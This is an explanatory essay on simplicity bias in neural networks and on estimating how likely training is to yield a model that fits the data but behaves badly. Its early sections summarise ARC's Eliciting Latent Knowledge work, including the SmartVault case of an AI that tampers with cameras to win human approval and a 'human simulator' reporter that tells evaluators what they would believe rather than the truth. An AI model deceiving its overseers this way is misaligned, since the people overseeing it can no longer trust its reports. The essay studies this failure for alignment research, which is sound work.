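# Simplicity bias in neural networks and the likelihood of learning a bad model that fits the training data

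## Many models fit the same data: how likely is a bad one?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Modern networks usually have many more weights than examples, so many different settings of the weights fit the examples, and these settings can produce different outputs on any other input. A consistent model is one that gives the right output on every training example, whatever it does on other inputs.

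Simplicity bias is the tendency of randomly chosen weights to produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. Machine learning researchers became interested in it because it might explain why large networks do well on new data, even though classical learning theory predicted they would do badly. It also matters for AI safety. If some models that fit the training data would behave dangerously on new inputs, the bias affects how often training will produce one.

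Some models certainly fit the training data but do badly on new data. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) discusses a 2017 experiment in which Wu and colleagues used an extra "attack" data set to raise a standard network's error on new data from a few percent to nearly 100 percent. It is much harder to determine how often ordinary training would produce such a network by chance.

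### The diamond in the SmartVault

In December 2021, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, published an example that shows why the likelihood of a bad model matters. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond from thieves. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system does it. The system's main component is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions and predicts the footage that will follow. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a search procedure picks actions that they would judge favorably.

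Some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine to a person even though the diamond is gone. A predictor that correctly forecasts this footage must somewhere represent the tampering that produces it. ARC proposed extracting that information with a reporter, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal.

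People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they are sure of. In the simplest version of the plan, a weak AI runs the vault for a while. Its actions are easy to follow and its attempts at tampering are obvious, so human labelers get every answer right. The trainers hope that a reporter that answers truthfully in these easy cases will still do so in cases nobody can follow.

Christiano and colleagues supposed that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The reporter they want, the direct translator, converts the values the predictor has worked out into the human's terms. For instance, the predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the human has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the vault" and "in the robber's pack". The translator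 finds the diamond among the points and sets the human's variable to match.

The human simulator uses almost none of this. It predicts what a person would conclude from the actions and footage alone, and gives that as its answer. On the easy questions the person would be right, so both reporters give identical answers and have identical training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. When tampering is good enough to fool a person, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. The report concluded that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find", gradient descent being the standard way of adjusting weights to reduce loss.

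Even this assumes that the labelers make no mistakes. If they do, the simulator copies the mistakes and scores better than the translator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved that when the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a pattern an agent can learn, every optimal agent simulates the evaluator. The honest agent then no longer fits the training data, so no bias among the models that do fit can favor it.

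ARC also counted an answer as bad only if the question is about something plain and concrete, the answer is clearly false, and the model has the information that shows it is false. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, Cotra explained that humans must be able to understand the outcome, but not necessarily the thief's method. For example, a person who could never follow how the diamond was taken from the room still understands what it means for it to be gone.

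### A method that ignores the odds

ARC's researchers test ideas with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a situation in which it would produce a bad reporter. The builder may object that the situation is incoherent or that training would produce the good reporter instead. If the objection fails, the builder has to propose another strategy.

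In one round, the builder suggests that the people who plan the tampering should also label the results, since they know about tricks that an observer would miss. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer now gets some training examples wrong. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks for every trick a human could have thought of. That reporter fits the new labels but still fails once the AI exploits a physical effect that no human knows about.

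The breaker doesn't have to show that training is likely to produce the bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues wrote that a strategy must not fail if the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, "regardless of how likely that is". The breaker's story only has to be plausible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) explained that he rules out an algorithm if he can tell a story of its failure that contradicts nothing he knows about the world. He thought one such story, in which an AI hacks the cameras to win human approval, was pretty likely to come true eventually but far from certain, and that was enough for him to reject the algorithm. ARC's reasons for this strict standard mainly concerned more capable future systems. It also considered penalties on complexity and computing time that might tip training toward the translator.

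Later formal work is similar. Friedl and colleagues replace the human with any mechanism that grades answers. In one of their examples, an agent learns from an engineer's verdicts to label code as correct or incorrect. Even if every verdict in training is right, "predict whether the code is correct" and "predict what the engineer would say" are both optimal in training, and they differ only on code whose flaws the engineer would miss. The general theorem applies to a training strategy that treats all agents that perform optimally in training equally. If the evaluator would err anywhere outside the training conditions, such a strategy may output the agent that simulates the evaluator.

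The theorem shows that training of this kind cannot guarantee an honest agent, but it doesn't give the probability of a dishonest one, which could be one in two or one in a billion. It also assumes that the learner is indifferent among all the optimal agents. A learner with a strong bias toward simple functions would favor some of these agents over others, though it could favor a dishonest one.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since taken up the question of frequency. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate, from a trained model's structure, how often the model would cause a catastrophe. Christiano, who now runs ARC, wrote in *returning to arc* (2026) that only very crude tools exist to control how models generalize.

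### Volume, prior and posterior

To quantify the chance of a bad model, we need a way to measure sets of models. Valle Pérez and colleagues supplied the starting point, the parameter-function map, which takes each setting of a network's weights to the input-output function the network computes. Many settings lead to the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function.

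The volume of a function f is the share of parameter space whose settings compute it, weighted by the initialization distribution, from which a network's weights are randomly drawn before training. Volume is therefore the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes f, also called the prior, P(f).

Now take a training set S. Draw weights at random, keep them if the network gets every example in S right, discard them otherwise, and repeat many times. The functions in the kept pile follow the Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S). For a function that fits S,

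P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the sum of the priors of all the functions that fit. For a function that gets even one example wrong, the posterior is zero. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, obtain the formula from Bayes' rule by setting the likelihood of the data to 1 for functions that fit and 0 for the rest. Since P(S) is the same for every function, the training data eliminate some candidates and leave the relative odds of the others alone. If f had a thousand times the prior of g and both fit, f has a thousand times the posterior of g.

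This supports two different claims about a training method. The first is that some model that fits the data is bad. The second is that the bad models that fit hold a share p of the volume, where p is the sum of the priors of the bad functions that fit, divided by P(S). ARC's breaker has to show only the first, which is true whether p is one in a billion or nine in ten. Anyone deciding whether to switch on the SmartVault would want to know how large p is.

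Because p is a ratio, it depends only on how the volumes compare, even if all of them are tiny. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the chance that random weights would reproduce the behavior of Pythia 31M, a small trained language model, to within a narrow tolerance. Their estimate was about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8), a one followed by 360 million zeros. Nobody will find a language model by drawing weights at random, but the other models that fit the same data may have even smaller volumes.

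There is a larger gap between the posterior and real training. The posterior describes drawing weights at random until they fit the data, but engineers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which starts from one random draw and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error on small batches of data. The probability that SGD ends at f, written P_SGD(f|S), may therefore differ from P_B(f|S). Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed informally that SGD samples the region of zero training error close to uniformly. Scherlis and Belrose think it is probably false that training real networks literally samples from the Bayesian posterior, though they endorse weaker versions of the claim. So p is the chance of a bad model under random sampling, and it applies to trained models only to the extent that P_SGD(f|S) matches P_B(f|S).

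### Twenty-seven settings of a single unit

All of these quantities can be worked out by hand for a small enough network. Take a single unit with two inputs, x1 and x2, each either 0 or 1. The unit outputs 1 when w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b > 0 and outputs 0 otherwise. Let each of the weights w1 and w2 and the threshold term b be -1, 0 or 1, with equal probability. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 settings, and sorting them by b gives the whole parameter-function map:

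| b | Functions computed, with the number of settings for each |
|---|---|
| -1 | always 0 (8), AND (1) |
| 0 | always 0 (4), x1 (1), x2 (1), OR (1), "x1 and not x2" (1), "x2 and not x1" (1) |
| 1 | always 1 (4), NOR (1), "not x1" (1), "not x2" (1), "x1 or not x2" (1), "x2 or not x1" (1) |

When b is -1, for example, the sum can exceed zero only if both weights and both inputs are 1. The setting with both weights equal to 1 therefore computes AND, which outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, and the other eight settings with b = -1 always output 0. Of all 27 settings, 12 compute "always 0", 4 compute "always 1", and the remaining 11 each compute a different function.

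Two binary inputs have 16 possible functions, so three are missing. No single unit of this kind can compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1, or its opposite, XNOR, whatever its weights. NAND, the opposite of AND, is missing only because so few values are permitted. A unit with both weights equal to -2 and b = 3 would compute it.

The prior is already very uneven, at 12/27 for "always 0" and 1/27 for AND. Some of this comes from the design of the example. "Always 1" is just as simple as "always 0" but has a third of the volume, because a sum of exactly zero counts as an output of 0, and such coarse weights often produce that sum. But the general pattern also appears with continuous weights. In *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) studied a single unit with n binary inputs, no threshold term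 and weights drawn from a symmetric continuous distribution such as a Gaussian. They proved that the number of input combinations on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2^n - 1. With seven inputs, "always 0" therefore has a prior of 1/128, although there are 2^128 possible functions. They also found that adding a threshold term strengthens the bias toward constant and nearly constant functions.

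Now train the small unit on two examples: the input (0,0) should give 0, and the input (1,0) should give 0. Four functions fit.

| Function | Output on (0,1) | Output on (1,1) | Settings | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12/15 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/15 |
| x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/15 |
| "x2 and not x1" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/15 |

Fifteen of the 27 settings fit the training data, so P(S) is 15/27. The posterior probability of "always 0" is therefore 12/27 divided by 15/27, or 80 percent. Of the functions that fit, only AND and x2 output 1 on the unseen input (1,1), so the measure gives a probability of 13/15, about 87 percent, that the output there is 0.

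Suppose the examples really came from the function "always 0". Three other functions also fit them, and each is wrong on at least one input. These three bad functions are three quarters of the candidates, but they make up 3/15, or 20 percent, of the volume.

Suppose instead that the true function is AND. The training set, the unit and the prior haven't changed, and three of the four functions that fit the data are still bad. But those three now take up 14/15 of the volume, or 93 percent.

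It matters whether one asks if a bad model exists, what fraction of the functions are bad, or what fraction of the volume is bad. A bad model exists under both truths, as it will in nearly any realistic problem. The fraction of functions that are bad is also the same for both truths, and this holds in general. Two unseen inputs can be filled in four ways, and one is right whatever the truth is. With seven binary inputs there are 128 combinations. If the training set covers 64 of them, there are 2^64 ways to fill in the rest, and again one is right. If every function counted equally, we would expect a trained network to do no better than a coin flip on new data, but networks do far better. Only the fraction of volume can distinguish a favorable case from an unfavorable one, because it combines the prior with a fact about the world that the training data do not contain.

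Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, raise the same point against the volume hypothesis. This hypothesis claims that, among weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalize well occupy much more volume than those that do not. They observe that the training set doesn't determine whether a function generalizes well, because that depends on the target and the test inputs. They consider simplicity bias better defined, since one can compute the prior without knowing the target. If the target is simple, this bias then implies that good models occupy a large volume.

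In the SmartVault, the input (1,1) corresponds to a scene with undetectable tampering. For the small unit, the problem would be easy to fix by adding an example in which (1,1) gives 1. This would rule out "always 0" and "x2 and not x1", leaving the posterior split evenly between AND and x2. A fourth example, on (0,1), would decide between them. ARC's labelers can't fix the problem this way, because they would mislabel the scene they need to add.

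## Theory: why simple functions should fill more of parameter space

In the single unit with 27 settings, "always 0" had twelve times the volume of AND. This example is too small to establish a general rule, but algorithmic information theory gives a reason to expect one. The field studies how briefly computer programs can describe things, and its coding theorem, which Leonid Levin proved in the 1970s, implies that a function with a large volume must have a short description.

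### Short codes for common functions

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to specify it. Its ideal form, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object, written K(f) for a function f. A function on seven binary inputs has 128 outputs, so a program can always print them from a stored list of 128 bits. A short loop can print the outputs of "always 0", but most functions have no program much shorter than the list. There are 2^128 functions and fewer than 2^108 programs shorter than 108 bits, so fewer than one function in a million has a description more than 20 bits shorter than its list of outputs.

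K(f) is small if at least one short program outputs f. The proof of the coding theorem constructs such a program from the function's prior, P(f).

A code can give common functions short codewords, as Morse code gives the letter E a single dot. A function with prior P(f) gets a codeword of -log2 P(f) bits, rounded up. In the 27-setting example, "always 0" gets 2 bits, "always 1" gets 3, and each of the other eleven functions gets 5. With these lengths, it is always possible to choose codewords so that none is the beginning of another, which lets a computer tell where each one ends.

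A codeword can't be decoded without the codebook, and a codebook for 2^128 functions would be enormous, so the program rebuilds the codebook instead of storing it. The program contains a description of the parameter-function map, which covers the number of layers, the number of units in each, the formula each unit applies and the distribution of the initial weights. It runs through every possible setting of the weights, works out which function each one computes, adds up the probabilities for each function and assigns codewords by a fixed rule. Then it looks up the codeword for f and prints f. This would take an impractically long time, but Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of a program.

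The program consists of the codeword, the description of the map and some fixed instructions, so

K(f) ≤ -log2 P(f) + K(map) + O(1),

where O(1) stands for a constant that doesn't depend on the function or the network. Rearranging gives a ceiling on the prior:

P(f) ≤ 2^(-K(f) + K(map) + O(1)).

The number of weights barely affects this upper bound. Widening every layer from 100 units to 1,000 multiplies the number of weights by about a hundred, but changes the description of the map by only the few bits needed to write the new width. Valle Pérez and colleagues inferred that, to a first approximation, a function's prior shouldn't depend on how many parameters the network has. If so, a huge network need not favor complicated functions just because it can compute them.

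The constants can make the upper bound on a function's probability useless. Every function on two binary inputs can be written as four bits, and any description of the 27-setting unit is longer than that, so the bound is above 1 and rules nothing out. The same could be true with seven inputs, where K(f) is never much more than 128 bits. The theorem is informative only when the functions can be far more complex than the description of the network, such as when a network labels thousands of images.

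### A version that researchers can compute

No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity for every object, so nobody can test the bound in this form. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) proposed a practical version for any map from inputs to outputs:

P(x) ≤ 2^(-aC(x) + b).

Here P(x) is the probability that a random input to the map produces the output x, and C(x) is a computable estimate of x's complexity. For a neural network, the map's input is a setting of the weights, and its output is the function the network computes with those weights. The numbers a and b depend on the map but not on x. A common choice for C is Lempel-Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns in a string as one reads it from left to right.

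If a = 1, adding 20 bits of complexity lowers a function's ceiling by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. If a = 1/2, the factor is only 2^10, or about a thousand. Mingard and colleagues estimate a roughly as the base-2 logarithm of the number of functions the network can compute, divided by the complexity of the most complex one. Some networks can compute all 2^128 functions on seven inputs, while a single unit can compute at most about 2^33 of them. If the most complex function is about equally complex in both cases, a is roughly a quarter as large for the single unit, so its ceiling falls much more slowly as complexity increases.

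For the practical bound to apply, the map must be simple compared with its outputs, and many inputs must lead to the same output, since otherwise the probabilities couldn't vary. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that neural networks meet both conditions. They also report that the formula predicted the behavior of very different maps, including one that takes RNA sequences to the shapes they fold into and one used in financial mathematics to price options.

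The estimate C can also overstate complexity. A short program can print a million binary digits of pi, but a file compressor can't compress those digits any better than random ones. A map that often produced such strings would give high probabilities to outputs with high C, without violating Levin's theorem. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that the rigorous result covers only true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when it is large enough. They add that nobody fully understands why computable estimates work so well on small systems.

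### What the bound leaves open

The bound keeps complex functions rare, but a simple function can be rare too, because the bound sets only a high upper limit on its volume, which can be anywhere below that limit.

Only a little of the total probability can fall on functions whose prior is far below the upper bound. The shortest programs are a kind of code, so the sum of 2^(-K(f)) over all functions is at most 1. The functions whose prior is less than a millionth of 2^(-K(f)) therefore have a combined prior of less than one in a million, and a random draw of the weights will hardly ever produce one. Valle Pérez and colleagues mention similar lower bounds, which put typical outputs close to the upper bound on a logarithmic scale.

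This is less reassuring once there are training data, because the functions that fit the data may have a total prior probability far below one in a million. The right answer could then be a simple function with a tiny volume, while more complex functions fill most of the volume consistent with the data. So having a short description would not be enough to guarantee that a model that reports the truth gets a large share of the posterior.

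The theorem also does not prove that a network is biased. For example, suppose a look-up table has seven binary inputs and one weight for each of the 128 input combinations, and the sign of the weight determines the output. Under a symmetric initialization, every function has the same prior, 2^(-128). This satisfies the bound, because no function needs much more than 128 bits to describe. But a training example provides no information about the output for any other input, so the table never generalizes. Adding a thousand weights that have no effect would give each function many more parameter settings and still leave all the priors equal.

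The theorem does rule out a strong bias toward complex functions in a simple map, such as a network with a short blueprint. Among N functions, most have a complexity close to log2 N or higher, so the upper bound on their prior is near the average of 1/N, ignoring the constants. Any function with a prior far above the average must therefore be one of the simpler ones.

The derivation also assumed that the weights have a finite number of possible settings, so that the program could run through them all. Joar Skalse, a co-author of the paper on single units, said in an online discussion (posting as logical lunatic) that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to networks with continuous weights, and called it "essentially just an intuition pump" in this context. He may have conceded too much, because real computers store weights with finite precision, and the code would work equally well with approximate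 probabilities, provided a program could calculate them. Real-valued inputs are a more serious problem, because a network that accepts them can compute infinitely many functions, each usually with probability zero. Researchers therefore have to pick a finite set of inputs and treat two functions as the same if they agree on that set.

### Theorems about random networks

A proof that a bias exists has to start from the weights. Mingard and colleagues gave such a proof for a single unit with n inputs and no threshold term, showing that every possible count of 1s among its outputs is equally likely.

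The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies their signs. Suppose there are two weights, of sizes 3 and 5. If both are positive, the unit outputs 1 on three inputs, (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If the weights are 3 and -5, it outputs 1 only on (1,0). If they are -3 and 5, it outputs 1 on (0,1) and (1,1). If both are negative, it never outputs 1. Each of the four sign patterns therefore gives a different number of inputs with output 1, and a symmetric weight distribution makes the patterns equally likely. With any number of weights and almost any sizes, the sign patterns still give different counts and are equally likely.

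Very few functions have extreme counts. With seven inputs, "always 0" is the only function with a count of zero, so it fills 1/128 of parameter space, while the seven functions that the unit can compute with a count of one share another 1/128. Far more functions have intermediate counts, so each gets a smaller share on average. The bias is therefore toward low entropy, where entropy measures how evenly a function's outputs are divided between 0 and 1.

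Low-entropy functions are simple in the sense that short formulas can express them. If a function of n bits outputs 1 on only t inputs, a formula can list those inputs using fewer than 2·n·t ANDs and ORs. If it outputs 0 on only a few inputs, the formula can list those instead. Mingard and colleagues used this to derive a lower bound on how often the unit computes a simple function. With seven input bits, the probability that it computes a function expressible with fewer than 64 ANDs and ORs is at least 64/896, or about 7 percent. They estimate that this probability would be about 2^(-64) if all 2^128 functions were equally likely.

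However, entropy is a crude measure of simplicity. A function that copies its last input bit outputs 0 and 1 equally often, so it has the highest possible entropy. A function that assigns the same number of 0s and 1s in a scrambled order has the same entropy, so the theorem can't explain a preference between the two.

The same paper also considers deeper networks with layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In the limit of infinitely wide layers, adding ReLU layers strengthens the low-entropy bias for any inputs. Intuitively, this is because ReLUs never output negative numbers, so each layer makes the internal representations of different inputs more alike, and the final unit is more likely to give them the same output.

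De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that deep ReLU networks are simple in a different sense. Their networks have random Gaussian weights and sort n-bit strings into two classes. The proofs treat a network's outputs on any collection of inputs as jointly normally distributed, an approximation that becomes exact in the limit of infinitely wide layers.

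The distance between two strings is the number of bits in which they differ. For large n, the average distance from any given n-bit string to the nearest string that the network puts in the other class is at least √(n/(2π ln n)). This bound is about 5 for strings of 1,000 bits. If every function were equally likely, the nearest such string would typically differ by a single bit.

An adversary who picks the best bits to flip therefore needs only a few. Random flips are much less effective, and De Palma and colleagues proved that the average number needed to change the class grows in proportion to n. A rough calculation explains this. If the network's output is scaled so that its typical size is 1, flipping one bit changes it by about 2/√n in a random direction, and h flips change it by about 2√(h/n). The change reaches 1 when h is about n/4. Simulations of networks with two hidden layers gave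 about n/3, so a string of 1,000 bits would need over 300 random flips, compared with an average of two if all functions were equally likely.

Insensitivity to small changes in the input is a form of simplicity that many short programs lack. For example, the parity function, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in a string is odd, takes only a line of code, but flipping any bit changes its output. The theorem implies that a random network computes parity with a probability that is exponentially small in n. A preference for short programs alone would give parity a much higher probability, because its program hardly gets longer as the strings do.

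The result also depends on the activation function, the formula each unit applies to its total input. De Palma and colleagues note that for tanh, an S-shaped alternative to the ReLU, the distance to the nearest string of the other class can shrink exponentially as the network gets deeper. The distance still grows with n in the same way, but at realistic sizes a deep tanh network might be far more sensitive than a ReLU network. The coding bound doesn't reflect this difference because the description of the map is about equally short in both cases.

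### Volume near a solution

When a network outputs real numbers, almost no setting of the weights fits the data exactly, so it makes more sense to measure the volume of settings that fit approximately. Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes how this volume shrinks as the allowed error decreases.

Let V(ε) be the volume of the weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. If the loss is a sufficiently smooth function of the weights, then for small ε

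V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (ln 1/ε)^(m-1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, m is a whole number called its multiplicity, and c is a constant. Since ε is less than 1, a smaller λ gives a larger volume. If ε is one in a million, ε^λ is one in a million for λ = 1 and one in a thousand for λ = 1/2.

A network with three weights shows where the exponent comes from. Its output is a·(b1·x1 + b2·x2), with each weight drawn uniformly between -1 and 1. The loss is the average squared error on independent inputs with mean 0 and variance 1. If the target is always 0, any weights with a = 0 produce it, so the solutions include a surface in the three-dimensional parameter space. If the target is half of x1, the weights must satisfy both a·b1 = 1/2 and b2 = 0, so the solutions form only curves.

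| Allowed loss ε | Volume near "always 0" | Volume near half of x1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 1.8 × 10^-2 | 7.9 × 10^-5 | about 220 |
| 10^-6 | 1.8 × 10^-3 | 7.9 × 10^-7 | about 2,200 |
| 10^-8 | 1.8 × 10^-4 | 7.9 × 10^-9 | about 22,000 |

In one case the weights have to stay close to a surface, which restricts one direction and gives λ = 1/2, and in the other they have to stay close to a curve, which restricts two directions and gives λ = 1. In an ordinary statistical model with d parameters and a single best setting, all d directions are restricted and λ = d/2. Networks can have much smaller values because some weights have no effect when others take certain values. The multiplicity m can exceed 1 where sets of solutions cross. For example, with one input instead of two, the solutions for "always 0" would be the lines a = 0 and b = 0, and their crossing would give m = 2.

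Adding data has the same effect as tightening the tolerance. With N examples, the Bayesian posterior concentrates roughly on weights whose loss is within 1/N of the minimum. If two regions fit equally well, the odds in favor of the one with the smaller λ are therefore about N to the power of the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1/2 gives odds of about 100 to 1, and a difference of 10 gives odds of about 10^40 to 1.

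The learning coefficient is also connected to description length. Suppose two people have copies of the same long list of random weight settings. One can identify a setting that fits within ε by telling the other its position on the list. The first such setting should appear at around position 1/V(ε), and writing that number takes about log2(1/V(ε)) bits. Apart from the constant and the logarithmic term, this is λ·log2(1/ε), so each halving of the allowed loss requires about λ more bits.

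*From SLT to AIT*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, connects singular learning theory to algorithmic information theory. It derives an upper bound on the prediction errors of Bayesian learning in neural networks. The bound holds even when new data come from a different distribution than the training data, whereas standard singular learning theory assumes that all examples are drawn independently from the same distribution.

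A simpler bound of that kind holds for functions with outputs 0 and 1. Suppose a learner predicts each output by a vote among all the functions that fit the examples so far, weighted by volume, and then receives the correct answer. Each time the vote is wrong, the correct answer rules out functions that make up at least half of the remaining volume. The true function f is never ruled out, so the remaining volume never falls below P(f). The learner can therefore make at most log2(1/P(f)) mistakes, whatever the inputs and their order. For the 27-setting unit, that means at most one mistake if the true function is "always 0" and at most four if it is AND. The guarantee requires the correct answer after every mistake, which ARC's labelers couldn't supply after a well-hidden theft.

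None of this shows that λ is small for simple functions, as Skalse pointed out in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. He described a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials up to the fourth degree. Its parameters are arranged so that, among the polynomials through a single data point, a more complicated one leaves more directions free than a simple one. He concluded that this learner meets the theory's assumptions but would favor the complicated polynomial.

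The three-weight network can illustrate the same problem. If we add a fixed and very complicated function g to its output, every volume stays the same, but the function with λ = 1/2 is now g instead of "always 0". The coding bound still holds, because the description of the map now has to include g. Singular learning theory has no term for the complexity of the map. Defenders of the theory replied that λ measures how hard it is to represent a function in a particular model, and was never meant to measure simplicity in general. Skalse said he knew this, and that his point was that such a quantity can't explain good generalization without further facts about neural networks.

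A network can contain smaller networks. Suppose three hidden units are enough to produce the data and the learner has four. It can set the spare unit's outgoing weights to zero, which leaves its incoming weights free to take any value. Or it can make the spare unit a copy of another and divide the outgoing weight between the two in any proportion. Neither is possible when the data require all four units. This freedom gives functions that small networks can compute a lower λ, and it comes closer than the coding bound to explaining why simple functions have large volumes. Explaining good generalization still requires assuming that small networks describe the world well.

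It is also unclear how much λ matters when data are scarce. The formula becomes accurate as ε shrinks, which corresponds to many examples, but the puzzle is why networks generalize from few examples relative to their size. With so few examples, the constant c may matter more than the exponent λ. Classification is an extreme case. If the loss is the fraction of wrong labels, a solid region of parameter space fits perfectly, so λ is zero and all the information about simplicity is in c, which is the volume P(S) of the functions that fit. It is unclear, too, whether singular learning theory describes SGD, since its theorems concern Bayesian learning.

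### Which kind of simplicity?

Critics of the coding argument have complained that it is too general. A common output of any process, neural network or not, is compressible once one knows the process. A polynomial of very high degree is also a simple map from parameters to functions, yet fitting one often generalizes badly. The argument does require a simple map with many more parameter settings than functions, so it has some content. But it can't explain why one architecture does better than another. That would require knowing which simple functions have probabilities far below the upper bound in each architecture, and the bound doesn't identify them.

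Another complaint is that these studies of functions on finite sets use a baseline that ignores the distance between inputs. They treat "every function equally likely" as unbiased and find that networks are very far from it. In a network, or even in a single unit, each weight affects the outputs for many inputs at once, so similar inputs tend to get similar outputs. Nearly any statistical method has this property and would look strongly biased toward simplicity compared with that baseline.

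Skalse replied that measures on finite sets are informative even though they don't capture everything that matters. Researchers need finite sets to count functions at all, and if several different complexity measures all show the bias, the ideal measure probably would too. The reply is only partly convincing, because all of those measures could share the same flaw if the conversion to bit strings has already discarded the distances. The objection does weaken the claim that simplicity bias is special to neural networks. It matters less for estimating the chance p of a bad model, which depends on the actual volumes and not on whether other methods have similar ones.

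The value of p depends heavily on which kind of simplicity the volumes follow. Some critics think the bias is closer to smoothness than to short programs. A smooth function changes little between nearby inputs, so a preference for smoothness helps a network fill the gaps between its training examples, but helps much less with inputs unlike any of them. The theorems of De Palma and colleagues fit this view well, as does the fact that parity is rare.

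Circuit size is another candidate. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of simple operations, and its size is the number of operations it contains. A program can repeat one instruction a million times with almost no added length, but a circuit needs a separate piece for every repetition. So does a feed-forward network, in which signals pass through each layer once. A program can compute parity on n bits with a fixed amount of code plus the number n, but a circuit needs n - 1 XOR operations, so a penalty on circuit size would also make parity exponentially rare. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse wrote that he would expect fully connected networks, where every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, to favor small circuits or something very close to that, and he listed this as a conjecture to verify.

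Skalse's own counterexample to a bias toward short programs is also a problem for a bias toward smooth functions or small circuits. The identity function on bit strings, which returns its input unchanged, has a trivial program, is very smooth, and needs only wires as a circuit. Yet Skalse pointed out that it is hard for a fully connected network to learn. The network has no compact way to represent the rule "output bit i equals input bit i", because each output needs its own weights to pick out one input and ignore the others. He thought that the function that recognizes palindromes, strings that read the same backwards, has a small volume for the same reason.

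For example, two copies of the 27-setting unit, one for each output bit, compute the identity with probability 1/729, because one copy must compute x1 and the other x2, each with probability 1/27. Both copies always output 0 with probability 144/729. Each further output bit would multiply the identity's probability by another small factor, while the program for the identity would stay almost the same length.

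Skalse also described a network trained only on odd numbers. In binary, an odd number ends in 1, so the last output should be 1 in every training example. The network doesn't reliably copy the last bit of an even number. The small unit behaves the same way under random sampling. Suppose x2 is the last bit, and the training data are (0,1) and (1,1), both with output 1. Seven of the 27 settings fit. Four compute "always 1" and only one computes x2, so the correct rule has a posterior of 1/7, or about 14 percent. The simplicity bias is working as the theory predicts, and most of the volume that fits the data belongs to functions that fail on even numbers.

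## Experiments on networks with random weights

The unit with 27 weight settings is small enough that we can list them all. For larger networks, researchers estimate the prior by drawing random weights many times, working out which function the network computes each time, and counting how often each function appears.

### Ten billion draws

Valle Pérez and colleagues sampled random weights for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLUs each and one binary output. They wrote each function as a string of 128 bits, which are the outputs for each possible input in numerical order. They checked that the network could compute almost all of the 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions.

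Their largest sample had 10^10 draws. If every function were equally likely, a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no function twice. Instead, some functions came up again and again, and their frequencies closely followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank. The function with rank r had a probability of about

P(r) = 1 / (r · ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (89r),

so the curve gives the most common function about 1 percent of the draws. Nobody adjusted the constant 89 to match the data. It is roughly the value that makes the probabilities of all 2^128 functions add up to 1. The curve hardly changed when the researchers drew the weights from other Gaussian or uniform distributions.

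They estimated that the prior varies over 39 orders of magnitude, but most of that range is extrapolation. With ten billion draws, they couldn't measure a probability much below 10^-10, so the data cover about eight orders of magnitude. They got the rest by extending the curve to the last of the 2^128 functions. If the curve is right, the probability falls to 10^-10 at a rank of about 10^8, and the functions up to that rank hold only about a fifth of the volume, so most of the volume belongs to functions too rare for this experiment to measure individually.

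Valle Pérez and colleagues scored each function by its Lempel-Ziv complexity. The algorithm reads the function's output string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it forms a pattern that hasn't occurred before. The score is the number of words, averaged over a forward and a backward reading, times 7, the base-2 logarithm of the string's length. Constant strings get a score of 7 by definition. The function that copies its last input bit gives the string 010101..., which the algorithm cuts into "0", "1" and the rest, for a score of 21. A typical random string has twenty or more words and scores well over 100. The score depends on the order of the inputs, though the researchers reported that this made a negligible difference for simple orderings.

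In a sample of 10^8 draws, all the high-probability functions had low Lempel-Ziv complexity. The researchers left out functions that appeared only once, because one appearance in 10^8 draws gives an estimate of 10^-8 even if the true probability is far lower. Other complexity measures, such as the length of the shortest logical formula they could find for a function, gave a similar pattern.

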